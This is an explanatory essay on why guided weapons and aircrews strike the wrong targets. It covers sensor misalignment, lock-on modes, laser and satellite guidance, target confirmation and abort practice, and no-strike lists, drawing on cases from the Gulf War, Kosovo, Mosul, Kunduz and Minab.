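Sometimes the lock is on the wrong object from the start because two sensors are pointing at different places. A crew often find the truck with the aircraft's camera and then pass its direction to the missile, whose view is narrower. The infrared Maverick of 1983 had a field of view three degrees wide, or one and a half degrees when zoomed in, which at 5 km covers about 260 or 130 metres of ground. If the two sensors are misaligned by half a degree, the missile's view at that distance is centred 44 metres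 from the truck, so the church 40 metres away could be near the middle of the picture. A pilot who sees a warm rectangle there, where the truck should be, may well accept it.

An aircraft's own sight can also be on the wrong spot. The Washington Times (2004) obtained a confidential US Air Force report on a B-52 that bombed American troops in Djibouti in June 2003, killing a Marine. The investigator found that the navigators had let the cross hairs settle on a friendly position and then skipped the step of confirming the target. The Air Force later opened a second investigation.

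### The missile at Observation Post 4

In the 1991 Gulf War, an infrared Maverick missile killed seven US Marines, and published explanations still differ on whether the lock was wrong at launch or went wrong afterwards. On the night of 29 January, Marines in light armoured vehicles were fighting Iraqi tanks at an observation post on the Saudi border with Kuwait. According to the U.S. Marine Corps' *With the 1st Marine Division in Desert Shield and Desert Storm*, the pilots of two A-10 attack aircraft radioed that they could hardly see anything on the ground. One of them dropped a flare as a reference point, and it landed a few metres behind a Marine vehicle. The Marine controller reported an Iraqi tank 1,000 metres northeast of the flare. According to the U.S. Marine Corps' *U.S. Marines in Battle Al Khafji*, he also told the A-10 pilot that the flare marked a friendly position. The second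 A-10 then fired the Maverick, which hit the vehicle beside the flare.

Within days, the U.S. Department of Defense said the deaths occurred because the vehicle, which resembled the Iraqi ones nearby, was misidentified in very close combat. On that account, a person chose the wrong vehicle and the missile hit the vehicle it was aimed at. Time reported that the missile was flying toward an Iraqi tank when the hot exhaust of the Marine vehicle, which stood in between, diverted it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Friendly Fire* reported that the missile had apparently lost its lock. The Marines' own investigation found that a malfunction was the most likely cause. In *Bentzlin v. Hughes Aircraft Co* (1993), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, the families of the dead blamed a manufacturing defect.

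The U.S. Marine Corps' *U.S. Marines in the Persian Gulf, 1990-1991* puts the vehicle about 6,000 metres from the pilot's intended target. A three-degree view is only about 500 metres wide at 10 km, so the tank and the vehicle could have appeared in the same picture only if they were almost in line with the aircraft. That would fit Time's version. It fits poorly with the Defense Department's description of close proximity, although a pilot looking in the wrong place could still have picked the wrong vehicle. A recording of the seeker's picture at launch might settle the question.

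### Lock before launch and lock after launch

With lock before launch, the pilot sees the seeker's picture in the cockpit, places the gate on the truck, checks that it holds and fires. The U.S. Air Force describes the infrared Maverick's display this way. The pilot's last look at the target comes moments before launch, in the same image the missile will follow. After launch the missile sends nothing back, and the pilot can turn away. If the lock slips to the tractor two seconds later, nobody can tell until the missile hits.

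The drawback of locking on before launch is that the seeker has to detect the target while the missile is still on the aircraft. A weapon that locks on after launch can be launched from much farther away. It flies to the area where the target should be, switches on its seeker and picks out an image patch or an echo that fits its instructions. The last time anyone saw the target was before launch, through another sensor or in a file. Unless the weapon has a data link, no one sees what the seeker locked on to.

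In December 1988 a US Navy jet off Hawaii fired an unarmed practice Harpoon, an anti-ship missile with a radar seeker, at an old hulk. The missile hit the Indian freighter Jagvivek instead and killed a crewman. According to the Navy's statement in Deseret News' *Navy missile accidentally hits Indian merchant ship killing 1* (1988), the missile had passed close enough to the freighter's path for the seeker to guide on the freighter. Los Angeles Times' *Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says* (1988) adds that the jet launched from beyond visual range of both ships. The Navy said the freighter had entered a closed area, but its captain said that the Navy had given him the course he was on and had told him 40 minutes earlier that he was clear.

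Whoever was right about the course, the seeker locked on to a ship in front of it. According to the newspaper, the missile has a range of 65 miles and a speed of 684 miles per hour, so a flight at full range lasts nearly six minutes. A ship making 15 knots covers about 2.6 km in that time. To find the ship again, the seeker has to search a wide stretch of sea, and it could lock on to any other ship there.

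A data link lets a crew member see the weapon's view after launch. *The State of Precision Engagement* (Tirpak, 2000) describes the AGM-130, a rocket-assisted glide bomb with a television or infrared seeker that sends its picture back to the launching aircraft. A crew member watches the picture on a small screen and flies the bomb to the target with a hand controller. An Air Force weapons expert compared the view to "looking through a straw".

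### Laser spots and coordinates

A laser-guided bomb's sensor detects reflected laser light of the right kind, not an image of the target. The bomb steers towards the laser spot whether it is on the intended truck, a nearby church or a branch in front of both. Haave and Haun explain that in Kosovo, A-10s carried a receiver that showed where another aircraft's laser was landing, so the pilot directing the attack could check the spot before letting the other crew release a bomb. This check could reveal a misplaced spot, but not whether the truck had been correctly identified.

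Someone has to keep the laser spot on the target until impact, which exposes the crew to enemy fire but also keeps a person watching the target. A laser-guided version of the Maverick missile hit its target in all 15 test shots, but in 1983 the Air Force planned to buy none because it wanted a missile that a pilot could launch and leave.

A satellite-guided bomb compares its own position with a set of coordinates and steers towards them. It doesn't need an image of the target or a laser spot on it, so smoke, darkness and look-alikes don't affect it. According to Tirpak, B-2 bombers put 90 percent of their satellite-guided bombs within 12 metres of the target in 1999. Their crews could also refine the coordinates before release by comparing them with a fresh radar map. But if a truck drives away at 30 km/h as the bomb falls, it will be 250 metres away half a minute later, and the bomb will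 hit whatever is in its old place.

None of these guidance systems can correct any of the four errors on its own. They correct for wind and, in some cases, for the target's movement. Anything more depends on whether a person is still watching and can divert the weapon:

| Guidance | Last human view of the target | Ambiguous image | Wrong inference | Wrong target file | Unseen civilians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
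| Image, lock before launch, no data link | Seeker's picture, just before launch | No | No | No | No |
| Image, lock after launch, no data link | Another sensor or a file, before launch | No | No | No | No |
| Image with data link | Seeker's picture, almost until impact | Often | Sometimes | Rarely | If in the narrow view |
| Laser spot | Camera of whoever holds the laser, until impact | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely | If in view |
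| Fixed coordinates | Any sensor or photograph, before release | No | No | No | No |

A data link helps most when the error comes from an ambiguous image, because the picture sharpens as the weapon approaches. But the viewer has little time to act. By the earlier estimate, a viewer has an even chance of identifying the truck at 1.8 km, and a weapon flying at 250 metres per second covers that distance in about seven seconds. A laser operator usually has longer, since a bomb dropped from 4,500 metres takes some 30 seconds to fall. But the operator's camera stays with the aircraft, so it doesn't close in on the target as the bomb does. It may be better than a camera on the weapon for noticing a family walking out of the church, if the operator has not zoomed in too far.

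A few more seconds of video are less likely to correct a wrong inference, as in the Kabul strike of 2021, unless they show something that plainly contradicts it, such as a farmer uncovering a load of irrigation pipe. An error in the target file is even harder to notice from the air. The file on the Minab school described it as a naval building. An operator with orders to hit that building would see a building in the expected place, and the laser spot would stay as steady on its roof as on any other.

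## How aircrews confirm a target or call off a strike

Aircrews make most of their checks before release, because few weapons let anyone correct a mistake afterwards. Routines differ between forces, but a crew checking the truck beside the church would generally compare it with the description and coordinates they have received, then look again with a second sensor or from another side. If friendly troops are nearby, a controller on the ground would talk to the pilot until both are sure they see the same truck. The crew would also check what else is close to it, ask for clearance to attack, and keep watching until the weapon hits. A crew member or controller who sees something wrong can call an abort.

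Haave and Haun collected some of the most detailed public accounts of this work, from American A-10 pilots who flew in NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo. As airborne controllers, the pilots found targets, judged whether they were military and directed other aircraft onto them. They were proud of their record and resented many of their orders, so their complaints about headquarters need some discounting. But they also wrote frankly about delays, doubts and targets they missed.

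### From description to clearance

One morning, Major Pete Brotherton went looking for an armoured personnel carrier that a British jet had photographed more than a day earlier near Vranje, in southern Serbia. The house, driveway and freshly dug pit looked exactly as they did in the photograph, and the vehicle was still in the pit. It was very cold in the infrared picture from his Maverick missile, so nobody had run its engine that night. This was a reason for caution, because the pilots had learned that tempting targets that never moved were often decoys. Brotherton felt sure this one was real and fired. Small flashes in the smoke were probably its ammunition exploding, and the house beside it was untouched. The photograph had confirmed that he was in the right place, but it couldn't have exposed a decoy, because a decoy would also have matched its own photograph.

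Most of the information that reached the pilots was too old to be useful. Headquarters sent a daily list of suspected targets, but gathering the data, sending it out and flying to the area took 12 to 24 hours, and Haave calls the list generally useless. The pilots used their own eyes and stabilised binoculars to find about 80 percent of the targets they engaged.

A second look helps most when it addresses a particular doubt. At dusk in mid-May, Brotherton counted more than a dozen military vehicles and 75 to 100 troops in a field outside Vranje. He wanted to attack at once, but some of the green vehicles might have been civilian, and it was getting too dark for him to tell. He called over a Navy F-14 with a low-light camera. The attack began only after its crew made a diving pass and reported that the green vehicles were military too. The F-14 crew had a better sensor for identifying the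 vehicles in the dark, but they weren't fully independent, because Brotherton had already told them what he thought was there.

Flying closer also helps crews identify targets, but it exposes them to fire. At first the A-10s had to stay above 15,000 feet, which made small vehicles very hard to identify. By 6 April their commanders had lowered the limit to 10,000 feet. After NATO aircraft mistakenly attacked a civilian convoy on 14 April, the commanders let airborne controllers descend to 5,000 feet to identify targets. From a third of the original height, the same eye or camera could make out details a third as large on a target directly below. But the squadron told its pilots to keep searching from above 10,000 feet, because the enemy fired most of its missiles while a pilot was studying the ground and flying predictably.

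A controller on the ground can often see what the pilot can't, such as the side of a truck under its tarpaulin. An A-10 officer in Kuwait told reporters that ground controllers guided pilots directly to their targets in most cases (Elliott, *Pilots work to eliminate collateral damage*). Pilots over Kosovo had no friendly troops on the ground to do this.

Even when a controller is guiding the pilot, the two can agree on a description while looking at different objects. If the controller describes a truck beside a church and the pilot says he sees one, they may be looking at different villages in the same valley. The pilot's answer is a better test if it includes something the controller hasn't mentioned, such as a bridge just north of the church. If the controller can't see a bridge there, at least one of them is looking at the wrong place.

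Aircrews have to check what is around the target at that moment, because a no-strike list can include a church but not a tractor that parked beside it ten minutes ago. Late in the Kosovo campaign, Haave and his group commander found six artillery pieces at the exact coordinates that an army radar had given. A controller in a command aircraft asked about the nearest civilian building and vehicle, and the pilots reported a farm building 400 metres away and a car about two kilometres away. The operations centre in Italy then asked whether they could attack without damaging the farm building. Haave found this exasperating, since the rules didn't require approval for that target. The questions were sensible, but the centre relied on the pilots for the answers, so its review added little independent evidence.

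Clearance could also take so long that conditions changed and the strike became more dangerous to civilians. Haave reports that approval usually took 15 to 20 minutes when a target was in a restricted area or close to a village. He waited 25 minutes for approval to attack the trailer of missile canisters that he had found in a wood. The trailer was less than 100 metres from the nearest house, and when he first saw it he could have chosen a safer direction of attack. By the time approval came, low cloud meant he could attack only straight toward the village. His bullets might have bounced off the trailer into the houses, and he did not attack.

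In another case Brotherton waited 40 minutes for permission to attack three tanks and an armoured personnel carrier in open fields. A small white car stood near them, and while he waited, a civilian flatbed truck arrived and its occupants unloaded something. One of the civilian vehicles then left. When approval came, all four armoured vehicles were moving, and the personnel carrier reached a town before he could hit it. He blames the approval process for the lost targets. The delay also meant that headquarters approved the attack after the scene had changed. In the case of the truck by the church, a crew cleared to attack after such a wait would have to check the porch and the road again.

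### A hot object in Montenegro and a convoy in Kosovo

On the night of 4 May 1999, Captain Ron Stuewe flew low over the sea, looking for a radar on the coast of Montenegro. He pointed the seeker of an infrared Maverick missile at where the radar should have been and saw one hot object against a cold, dark background. It didn't look exactly like the radar van, but it was in the right place relative to its surroundings. He locked the missile on to it and had his thumb on the firing button.

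Stuewe had several reasons to fire. His squadron commander had told him to destroy the radar, he had taken considerable risks to get there, and the lock was good. But a lock doesn't identify an object, and only the object's position suggested that it was the radar. Stuewe had what he calls "a slight doubt" and held his fire. He writes that he wasn't going to destroy a Montenegrin hot-dog stand by mistake. Another pilot in the formation found a hot object, possibly the same one, and also decided not to attack.

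A few days later, in daylight, Stuewe looked through his binoculars and saw a van with two turning radar dishes, about 600 metres west of the position he had searched. The hot object may have been the van before it moved, in which case his decision let a real target go. The decision was still sound given what he knew, because a mistaken strike could have killed people, and he or another pilot could come back for the radar. Another A-10 pilot later destroyed it.

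On 14 April, aircraft attacked a civilian convoy near the town of Djakovica. An F-16 pilot serving as an airborne controller had found more than 100 vehicles there and asked other fighters to join the attack. Someone at the operations centre in Italy questioned what the convoy consisted of. The crew of the command aircraft then asked for a plane whose pilot had binoculars. Captain Marty McDonough went to look even though he was short of fuel, because he estimated that refuelling first would take at least 45 minutes.

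From 20,000 feet he could see without binoculars that most of the convoy wasn't military, because the vehicles were blue, red and bright silver. Through the binoculars he saw cars and tractors at the roadside, and a crowd of people in the fields, waiting for the explosions among their vehicles to stop. He radioed that the convoy was civilian, and the attacks stopped.

The review worked well once it began. Somebody who wasn't caught up in the attack asked whether the target was right, and a person with a different view answered. The F-16 pilot had told McDonough he was sure he was striking a good target. The colours, which an infrared camera can't record, were visible from about six kilometres up. But the review began only after the first bombs had fallen, and the same look beforehand could have prevented the attack.

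### Phil Haun's visit to his own targets

Pilots may never find out whether a doubt that made them hold fire was justified, or what their strikes hit. *Attacking Fielded Forces* (Haun, 2019) describes a rare attempt to find out what was hit. Phil Haun flew 28 missions over Kosovo between 31 March and 7 June 1999 and carried out 73 airstrikes. In May 2010 he returned with a driver who also interpreted, visited six of the places he had attacked, and compared what local people remembered with the reports he had written after each flight. The witnesses supported his reports wherever he had seen and identified the target himself, but contradicted the one report in which he had inferred what the target was from other signs.

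The first of the two strikes Haun describes in detail took place on 8 April. The crew of a radar aircraft had reported a convoy of 50 vehicles west of Pristina, but Haun went to look and found that it was refugees. The radar crew then relayed a Predator drone's report of two armoured personnel carriers and a tank nearby. Haun rolled his aircraft over and saw one large and two small armoured vehicles approaching a T-junction in a village. In the picture from his infrared Maverick, he identified the large one as a 2S1, a Soviet-designed tracked howitzer, rather than the reported tank. He locked on and fired. The vehicle burst into flames, and sparks and black smoke suggested that ammunition inside it had exploded. When he reviewed the video after landing, it still looked like self-propelled artillery.

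In 2010 Haun found the junction and met two brothers who had fought in the Kosovo Liberation Army. They told him that Serbian troops had kept two armoured personnel carriers and a tracked artillery piece under a building in a yard. One brother had watched from a field three kilometres away as an A-10 fired a missile at the artillery piece while it was pulling out to follow the carriers. The walls of nearby houses still had marks from the explosion. The brothers said that 16 people died and that the second explosion killed or wounded another 55. Haun doubts those figures because the building showed fairly little damage, but their account matched his report on the type of vehicle, its location and what it was doing.

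The second strike took place on 12 May. The day before, a drone had detected 20 Serbian military vehicles going into a large L-shaped building, and two A-10s from Haun's squadron had fired on it. Their pilots reported secondary explosions and strange yellowish-green smoke. Haun made a note to look for similar buildings. Near the village of Viti he found a metal barn about 60 metres long. Muddy tracks from heavy vehicles led to it from newly dug earth banks like those the Serbs used to protect their tanks, and intelligence had reported armour in the village. He radioed this information and, while refuelling, received permission to attack. He hit the barn with one of two 500-pound bombs, then two Turkish F-16s attacked it, and yellowish-green smoke rose from the fire.

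For more than ten years Haun believed he had destroyed Serbian armour. When he visited the farm, the owner's son told him that the tanks had used the barn and had made the tracks and earth banks, but that the troops had left the day before the attack. The farmer and his wife had then moved their tractor, their car and 60 sheep into the barn for safekeeping. When the first bomb struck, the couple were in the farmhouse, which adjoined the barn. They fled to the woods and saw everything in the barn burn, though the house survived. The family bore no grudge and celebrated the date of the bombing every year.

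Haun points out that none of his clues was wrong. But the tracks, the banks and the intelligence all resulted from tanks having been there, and none of them could show whether the tanks were still inside. Having several clues made the case feel stronger without adding much evidence on that question. The same kind of wrong inference led to the Kabul strike of 2021. In Haun's case, smoke then seemed to confirm that the tanks were inside because it looked like the smoke from the building attacked the day before, but when the farmer's wife was asked in 2010 what could have produced it, she shrugged.

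He draws two conclusions that apply well beyond Kosovo. The first is that nothing replaces seeing the target at the time of the attack. The second is that no target is really fixed, because a building's use can change overnight. The barn, for example, changed hands in about a day. In his experience, strikes based on intelligence more than six hours old seldom succeeded.

Haun calls his evidence anecdotal and biased. He had little time, and unexploded bombs kept him away from sites far from the main roads, where the Serbs had put many of their decoys. He chose several sites because they were near major roads and he could find them on Google Earth. He had flown the A-10, an aircraft built for attacking ground forces, for 2,000 hours, so other pilots probably did worse. The witnesses were describing events from eleven years earlier to a visitor from the air force that had attacked their enemies,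 and he couldn't vouch for everything they told him.

Six strikes are also too few to give an error rate. One identification was inferred. The other five rested on direct sight, and witnesses supported all five. If Haun's direct identifications were wrong 45 percent of the time, the chance of getting five right in a row would be 0.55⁵, or about 5 percent. So even if he had picked the sites at random, five successes would rule out only a very high error rate. The barn is more useful for explaining how a careful pilot can be wrong than for measuring how often it happens.

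Haun writes that pilots often made little effort to tell decoys from real vehicles, because they had plenty of bombs and few targets, and preferred wasting a bomb to letting a tank escape. That choice is reasonable when the worst outcome is bombing a wooden decoy, but not when the object might be a family's barn. The proof a crew requires before striking should therefore depend on what else the target could be.

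Better cameras have since removed some of the difficulty. In Afghanistan in 2004, Haun used a targeting pod with a camera so sharp that from medium altitude he could often tell men from women by their walk. It would have helped him identify a vehicle he couldn't make out on the road, but not see inside a closed barn, although someone watching with such a camera the day before might have seen the tanks leave.

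### Sixty-five seconds near Mosul

*Navy Pilot's Gutsy Last-Second Call Saves Civilian Lives Near Mosul* (Seck, 2017) describes a strike that Navy F/A-18 crews called off in mid-April 2017 near Mosul, Iraq, where coalition-backed forces were fighting Islamic State. The crews had clearance to attack a building and were about 20 seconds from releasing their bombs, which would have taken up to about 45 seconds more to reach it. One crew member thought he saw someone leave a building. He couldn't tell whether the person was a fighter or a civilian, so he called an abort over the radio. Over the next ten minutes, the crews watched hundreds of civilians come out of the buildings next to the one the person had left. They estimated that the strike would have harmed many of them.

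At most 65 seconds would have passed between the sighting and the impact. During the first 20, the crew could have aborted by keeping the bombs on the aircraft. After that, someone would have had to steer the bombs away, which is possible only with some weapons. If the crew member had needed five seconds to notice the person and decide, and two to speak, and the pilot had needed two more to react, the abort would have taken nine seconds. Another eleven seconds of hesitation would have used up the time to abort before release.

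Longer watching by itself would not have revealed the danger. If the civilians came out at a steady rate over ten minutes, only about a tenth of them would have been in view when the bombs hit, and the rest would still have been indoors, out of sight of any camera. The crew saw only one person in the open and didn't know who it was. Under a rule that requires positive identification before an attack, they didn't need to know that to call off the strike. To attack, they had to be sure enough that the target was lawful and that the expected harm to civilians was acceptable, so an unanswered question about either was enough to stop.

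The abort also worked because one person could make the decision. Headquarters often took 15 to 20 minutes to approve a target in Kosovo, but the crew member here had only 20 seconds. If the crew member had needed permission to stop the attack, the bombs would have landed long before anyone answered. Distant staff can help review a target before a crew begins its final approach, but in the last minute the review has to come from people who are already watching and can speak to the pilot directly.

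The story comes from Captain James McCall, who commanded the air wing but wasn't in the cockpit. He told it with some pride while the US military was investigating other strikes near Mosul that had reportedly killed scores or hundreds of civilians. There is no reason to doubt the outline, but the timings are round numbers from memory. He also said his pilots had called off other strikes because they weren't certain what else a bomb would hit. He didn't say how many, so his account doesn't show how often crews have such doubts or act on them.

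### Steering a weapon away, and the duty to cancel

If the crew member had seen the person a moment after release, the crew might still have been able to divert the weapon by moving the laser spot or, with some weapons, by sending a new aim point through a data link. Haun mentions the GBU-15, a glide bomb that sends its picture to the cockpit until impact. American crews call deliberately diverting a weapon in flight "shift cold".

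Under the law of war, Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't a military objective, that it has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. It also requires planners to do everything feasible beforehand to verify the target, so attackers can't avoid the duty to cancel by choosing not to look.

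"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. A crew with a laser on the target and 30 seconds left can cancel the strike, but a crew whose missile stopped sending pictures at launch usually can't, even if it learns of the error immediately. With such a weapon, the crew has to carry out nearly all of its legal duty before release.

Lawyers disagree about how the law should classify diverting a weapon. *Scenario 27*, from the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre on cyber defence in Estonia, examines an invented case in which a state fires a missile at a building it believes to be military. While the missile is in the air, the state's command centre learns that the building is a home with civilians inside and steers the missile into an empty car park nearby.

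On one view, diverting the missile into the car park is still part of the original attack, since the aircraft, the weapon and the people controlling it are the same. But the same reasoning would apply to someone who steered a missile towards a place with more civilians. On a second view, the diversion counts as a cancellation if its only purpose is to reduce harm to civilians. This makes the law depend on the attacker's motive, which the definition of an attack otherwise doesn't. CCDCOE prefers a third view, that the diversion both cancels the first attack and begins a new one, because somebody has knowingly chosen a new place for the missile to explode.

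Under that reading, the state would have to stop its missile from hitting the house, yet it would break the law by diverting it to the car park, the only harmless place in reach. A car park with no military use is a civilian object, and attacking civilian objects is unlawful. The analysis acknowledges this conflict and suggests that the attacker might have a defence, or that lawyers should reconsider what counts as a civilian object. The second suggestion seems closer to the purpose of the duty to cancel, at least when the diversion is made in good faith and the new place is empty. None of the three views supports letting the missile continue to the house.

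For a crew, the more pressing problem is finding an empty place for the weapon in time. A field beyond a church, for example, may have people in it by the time the weapon is falling. A crew that picked and checked a safe spot before release can use the remaining seconds to steer the weapon there.

### Two accidents on training ranges

Crews have also attacked the wrong place on training ranges, where no enemy was shooting at them and a procedure was in place to prevent such mistakes. On 12 March 2001, a Navy F/A-18 pilot at the Udairi range in Kuwait mistook an observation post for his target and dropped three 500-pound bombs on it. The bombs killed five Americans and a New Zealander and injured 11 other people. *Pilot Error Caused Bombing Deaths at Kuwaiti Range* (Rhem, 2001) reports the findings of the official investigation.

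The pilot was supposed to report that he had both the target and the friendly troops in sight. A controller on the ground would then declare him "cleared hot", meaning he could release his bombs. Investigators found that he apparently never made the report and that he released the bombs before he had clearance. The required report could have caught this mistake, because finding the observation post before attacking would have given him a chance to notice that he was aiming at it.

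Two other people might have caught the error. An airborne controller told the pilot "good nose position", which wasn't a standard phrase for this kind of mission. The investigators concluded that it falsely reassured the ground controller and possibly the pilot. Neither had confirmed the target, but the remark sounded enough like approval to make the attack seem to be going as planned.

As another check, the pilot had asked for the target to be lit up with an infrared pointer, so the ground controller apparently turned to the person operating it. While the controller was looking away, the aircraft lined up on the observation post. When he noticed, he immediately called "Abort, abort", but the bombs had already left the aircraft, and they exploded seconds later. He was seriously injured.

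The request for the pointer was reasonable, since the investigators found that the post and the target were hard to tell apart. But the controller, who could stop the attack, also had to arrange the extra check, and he couldn't watch the aircraft while he did it. If someone else had handled the pointer, or if the pilot had broken off until the controller was watching again, the controller might have called the abort in time.

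In January 2017, a student pilot in an F-16 made a similar mistake during night training at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. He fired his cannon at an observation position instead of the target and killed a civilian contractor. An instructor was supervising the flight but did not stop the attack before the student fired.

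## How churches, hospitals and schools are checked for, and how the checks have failed

From the air, a school or hospital often looks like any other large building, especially at night, though a pilot may notice a church tower. Armed forces therefore try to locate protected sites before a mission. American planners had listed the hospital in Kunduz as a protected site, but American forces still destroyed it in 2015. The planners' file on the school in Minab was years out of date.

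### What the law protects, and for how long

Churches, schools and homes are civilian objects, so nobody may attack them unless they become military objectives. Article 52(3) of Additional Protocol I covers objects that normally have a civilian purpose, such as places of worship, homes and schools. If an attacker doubts whether such an object is contributing effectively to military action, the attacker must presume that it isn't. A rumour that fighters sleep in a village church would not justify attacking it. Because the protocol lists these buildings only as examples, the rule arguably also covers the kind of truck that farmers drive.

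A church or school can lose its protection through military use. If soldiers put an observation post in a church tower, the church can become a military objective, provided that attacking it would bring a definite military advantage. It becomes a civilian object again once they leave. Even while they are there, the expected harm to civilians from an attack must not be excessive compared with that advantage.

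Hospitals have stronger protection. A hospital loses it only if someone uses the building for acts harmful to the enemy, such as storing ammunition or firing from the windows. Treating wounded fighters does not count as a harmful act, and neither does keeping the rifles staff have taken from them. Even when a hospital is misused, the attacker must give a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, and may attack only if the warning goes unheeded.

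The United States signed the protocol in 1977 but has never ratified it. Israel and Iran aren't parties either. All three must still follow the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and customary law, the rules that states accept as binding without a treaty. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), the duties to verify a target and to cancel a mistaken attack are part of customary law, so they applied at Minab.

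American lawyers long disputed the presumption that people and objects are protected in cases of doubt. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* of 2015 stated that customary law contained no such presumption. A July 2023 revision requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. This is close to Article 52(3), but it leaves open how much information is enough. The duty to verify matters more than the presumption for a building with an outdated label, because an old entry in a target database also counts as information, and a commander who trusts it may have no doubt.

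### Putting a church on the no-strike list

The best public description of the American procedure is an instruction by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology*, first issued in 2009. Each regional command keeps a no-strike list. Intelligence analysts find the sites on maps and satellite images, and other government departments and aid organisations submit others. An entry for the village church would record what the building is, where it stands and, ideally, an outline of its walls traced from a recent image.

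Measuring from a building's outline instead of its centre can change the result of the check. Suppose the church is 30 metres long, the truck stands 40 metres from its end wall, and the planned bomb could damage the church from up to 50 metres away, including an allowance for a slight miss. If the database holds only a point at the centre of the church, the measured distance is 55 metres and the church appears to be safe, even though its end wall is within the bomb's reach.

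Planners also draw a boundary around a large target such as a base. They treat the buildings inside it as part of the target and those outside it as possibly protected. If the boundary comes from an old image, planners may treat a building that has since become a school as part of the target.

Although a match on the list is strong evidence that something is wrong with a target, finding no match does little to show that the target is military, because analysts may never have surveyed the village or the congregation may have moved. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after the CIA mistook the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. A check against databases of protected sites could have caught the mistake, but George Tenet, the CIA's director, told Congress that the databases did not have the embassy's correct location.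 They still listed the address it had left in 1996.

### Estimating the harm to the church

Next, the staff prepare the collateral damage estimate using the Joint Chiefs' method. They ask whether they have positively identified the target, whether anything protected is within reach of the weapon, and whether another weapon or way of attacking could spare it. If not, they estimate how many civilians the attack would probably kill or injure. They then ask whether that number is excessive for what the attack would achieve, and whether a more senior commander has to make the decision.

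The analyst starts with cautious assumptions and does more detailed work only if the church is still at risk, as it is with the 50-metre bomb. A smaller weapon with a reach of 25 metres would leave a gap of 15 metres between its effects and the church wall. (Both distances are invented.) If only the larger bomb is available, the staff can consider a fuze that delays the explosion until the bomb is underground, so that the soil absorbs some of the blast and fragments. They can also choose the direction of approach. Bombs often land long or short of the aim point, so an aircraft flying parallel to the end wall is less likely to hit the church than one flying straight towards it.

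Timing affects the number of people at risk. A rough estimate multiplies three quantities:

expected casualties = people per square metre × floor area within reach × chance of harm

The 50-metre reach extends about 10 metres into the church. The church is 12 metres wide, so roughly 120 of its 360 square metres of floor are within reach. If 60 people were spread evenly through the church at a Sunday service, about 20 would be in that area. If each had a 50% chance of being hurt, the estimate would be 10 casualties. On a weekday morning with three people inside, the estimate would be 0.5. The staff might recommend waiting until the service ends, although the truck could leave first.

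The estimate also helps determine who can approve the attack. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a strike expected to kill 30 or more civilians needed the Secretary of Defense's approval. If rockets were stored in the church itself, the staff would have to show why it no longer belonged on the no-strike list before the commander could attack it.

People can still be hurt when the estimate is low. The Joint Chiefs' method leaves out weapons that malfunction and passers-by whose presence nobody could reasonably predict. It would also miss a funeral if the planners assumed an ordinary weekday. The whole calculation depends on identifying the target correctly. If the building at the aim point has the wrong label, the analyst may count the civilians next door but none of those inside.

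### Kunduz: a hospital on the list

Taliban fighters captured Kunduz on 28 September 2015. The next day Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) again sent American and Afghan officials the coordinates of its trauma hospital there. The hospital was on the American no-strike list. Early on 3 October an AC-130 gunship, an aircraft that circles its target and fires cannon from one side, destroyed the main building. General John Campbell, the American commander in Afghanistan, described the findings of the military's investigation that November, and US Central Command released a redacted version of the report in April 2016.

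The crew had taken off more than an hour early, without a normal briefing or the no-strike list for the area, because they thought American troops were under attack. During the flight, an electronics fault stopped the aircraft from sending video or exchanging electronic messages, so headquarters could not see what the crew saw or send them the missing data.

Afghan special forces wanted the gunship to hit an intelligence building that the Taliban had seized, about 400 metres from the hospital. The American commander on the ground authorised the attack but couldn't see either building. The crew received the right coordinates. But they believed somebody had fired a missile at them, so they had moved to a wider orbit, where their targeting system was less accurate. When they entered the coordinates, their sensors pointed at an open field more than 300 metres from the intelligence building. The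 crew looked around the field for a large building that fitted the description, and found the hospital.

The crew had a good chance to notice the mistake when the aircraft returned to its original orbit and the coordinates led the sensors to the correct building. A sensor operator noticed the difference, and the crew asked the controller on the ground for more detail. He described a compound with an outer wall, several buildings and an arched gate. The hospital compound also fitted that description, so it couldn't show which compound he meant, but the crew trusted it over the coordinates.

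The crew had come to attack fighters, but the sensors showed people walking around the compound and nobody doing anything hostile. The crew couldn't identify the hospital's markings in the dark. MSF's review found that the hospital was one of the few buildings in the city with its lights on, and that it had flags on the roof. A thermal camera may not show the lettering on a flag, for the same reason it may not show a painted red cross. The lack of hostile activity was a more useful warning because it didn't depend on reading a sign.

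About a minute before firing, the crew gave their headquarters at Bagram the coordinates of the building they were going to attack. Staff there had the no-strike list, but they didn't realise that the coordinates matched the hospital's entry on it. A computer that compared every proposed aim point with the outlines on the list could have raised an alarm if somebody had entered the coordinates, but that person would also have needed the authority to make the crew wait.

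The gunship opened fire at 2.08 a.m. An American officer at Bagram received a call from MSF at 2.20, but commanders did not understand what was happening until 2.37, when the aircraft had already stopped firing. By the military's timings, more than half of the attack came after the call. MSF says the attack lasted about an hour. It counted 42 dead: 24 patients, 14 staff and 4 people looking after relatives.

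The military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges. General Joseph Votel, the head of Central Command, acknowledged breaches of the law of war but said the term "war crime" was usually reserved for intentional acts. MSF wanted an independent inquiry but did not get one.

### Minab: a school with an old military label

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab stood beside a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images from 2013 show the building and the base as one compound, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school. By 2026, colourful murals ran along the schoolyard.

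On the morning of 28 February, teachers phoned parents to collect their children after hearing that bombs were falling on Tehran. The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* describes a father who came for his ten-year-old son and offered two young relatives a lift. They said their father was on his way. About ten minutes after he left, he heard the explosions. He later found two burned bodies in the rubble, which he believes were theirs.

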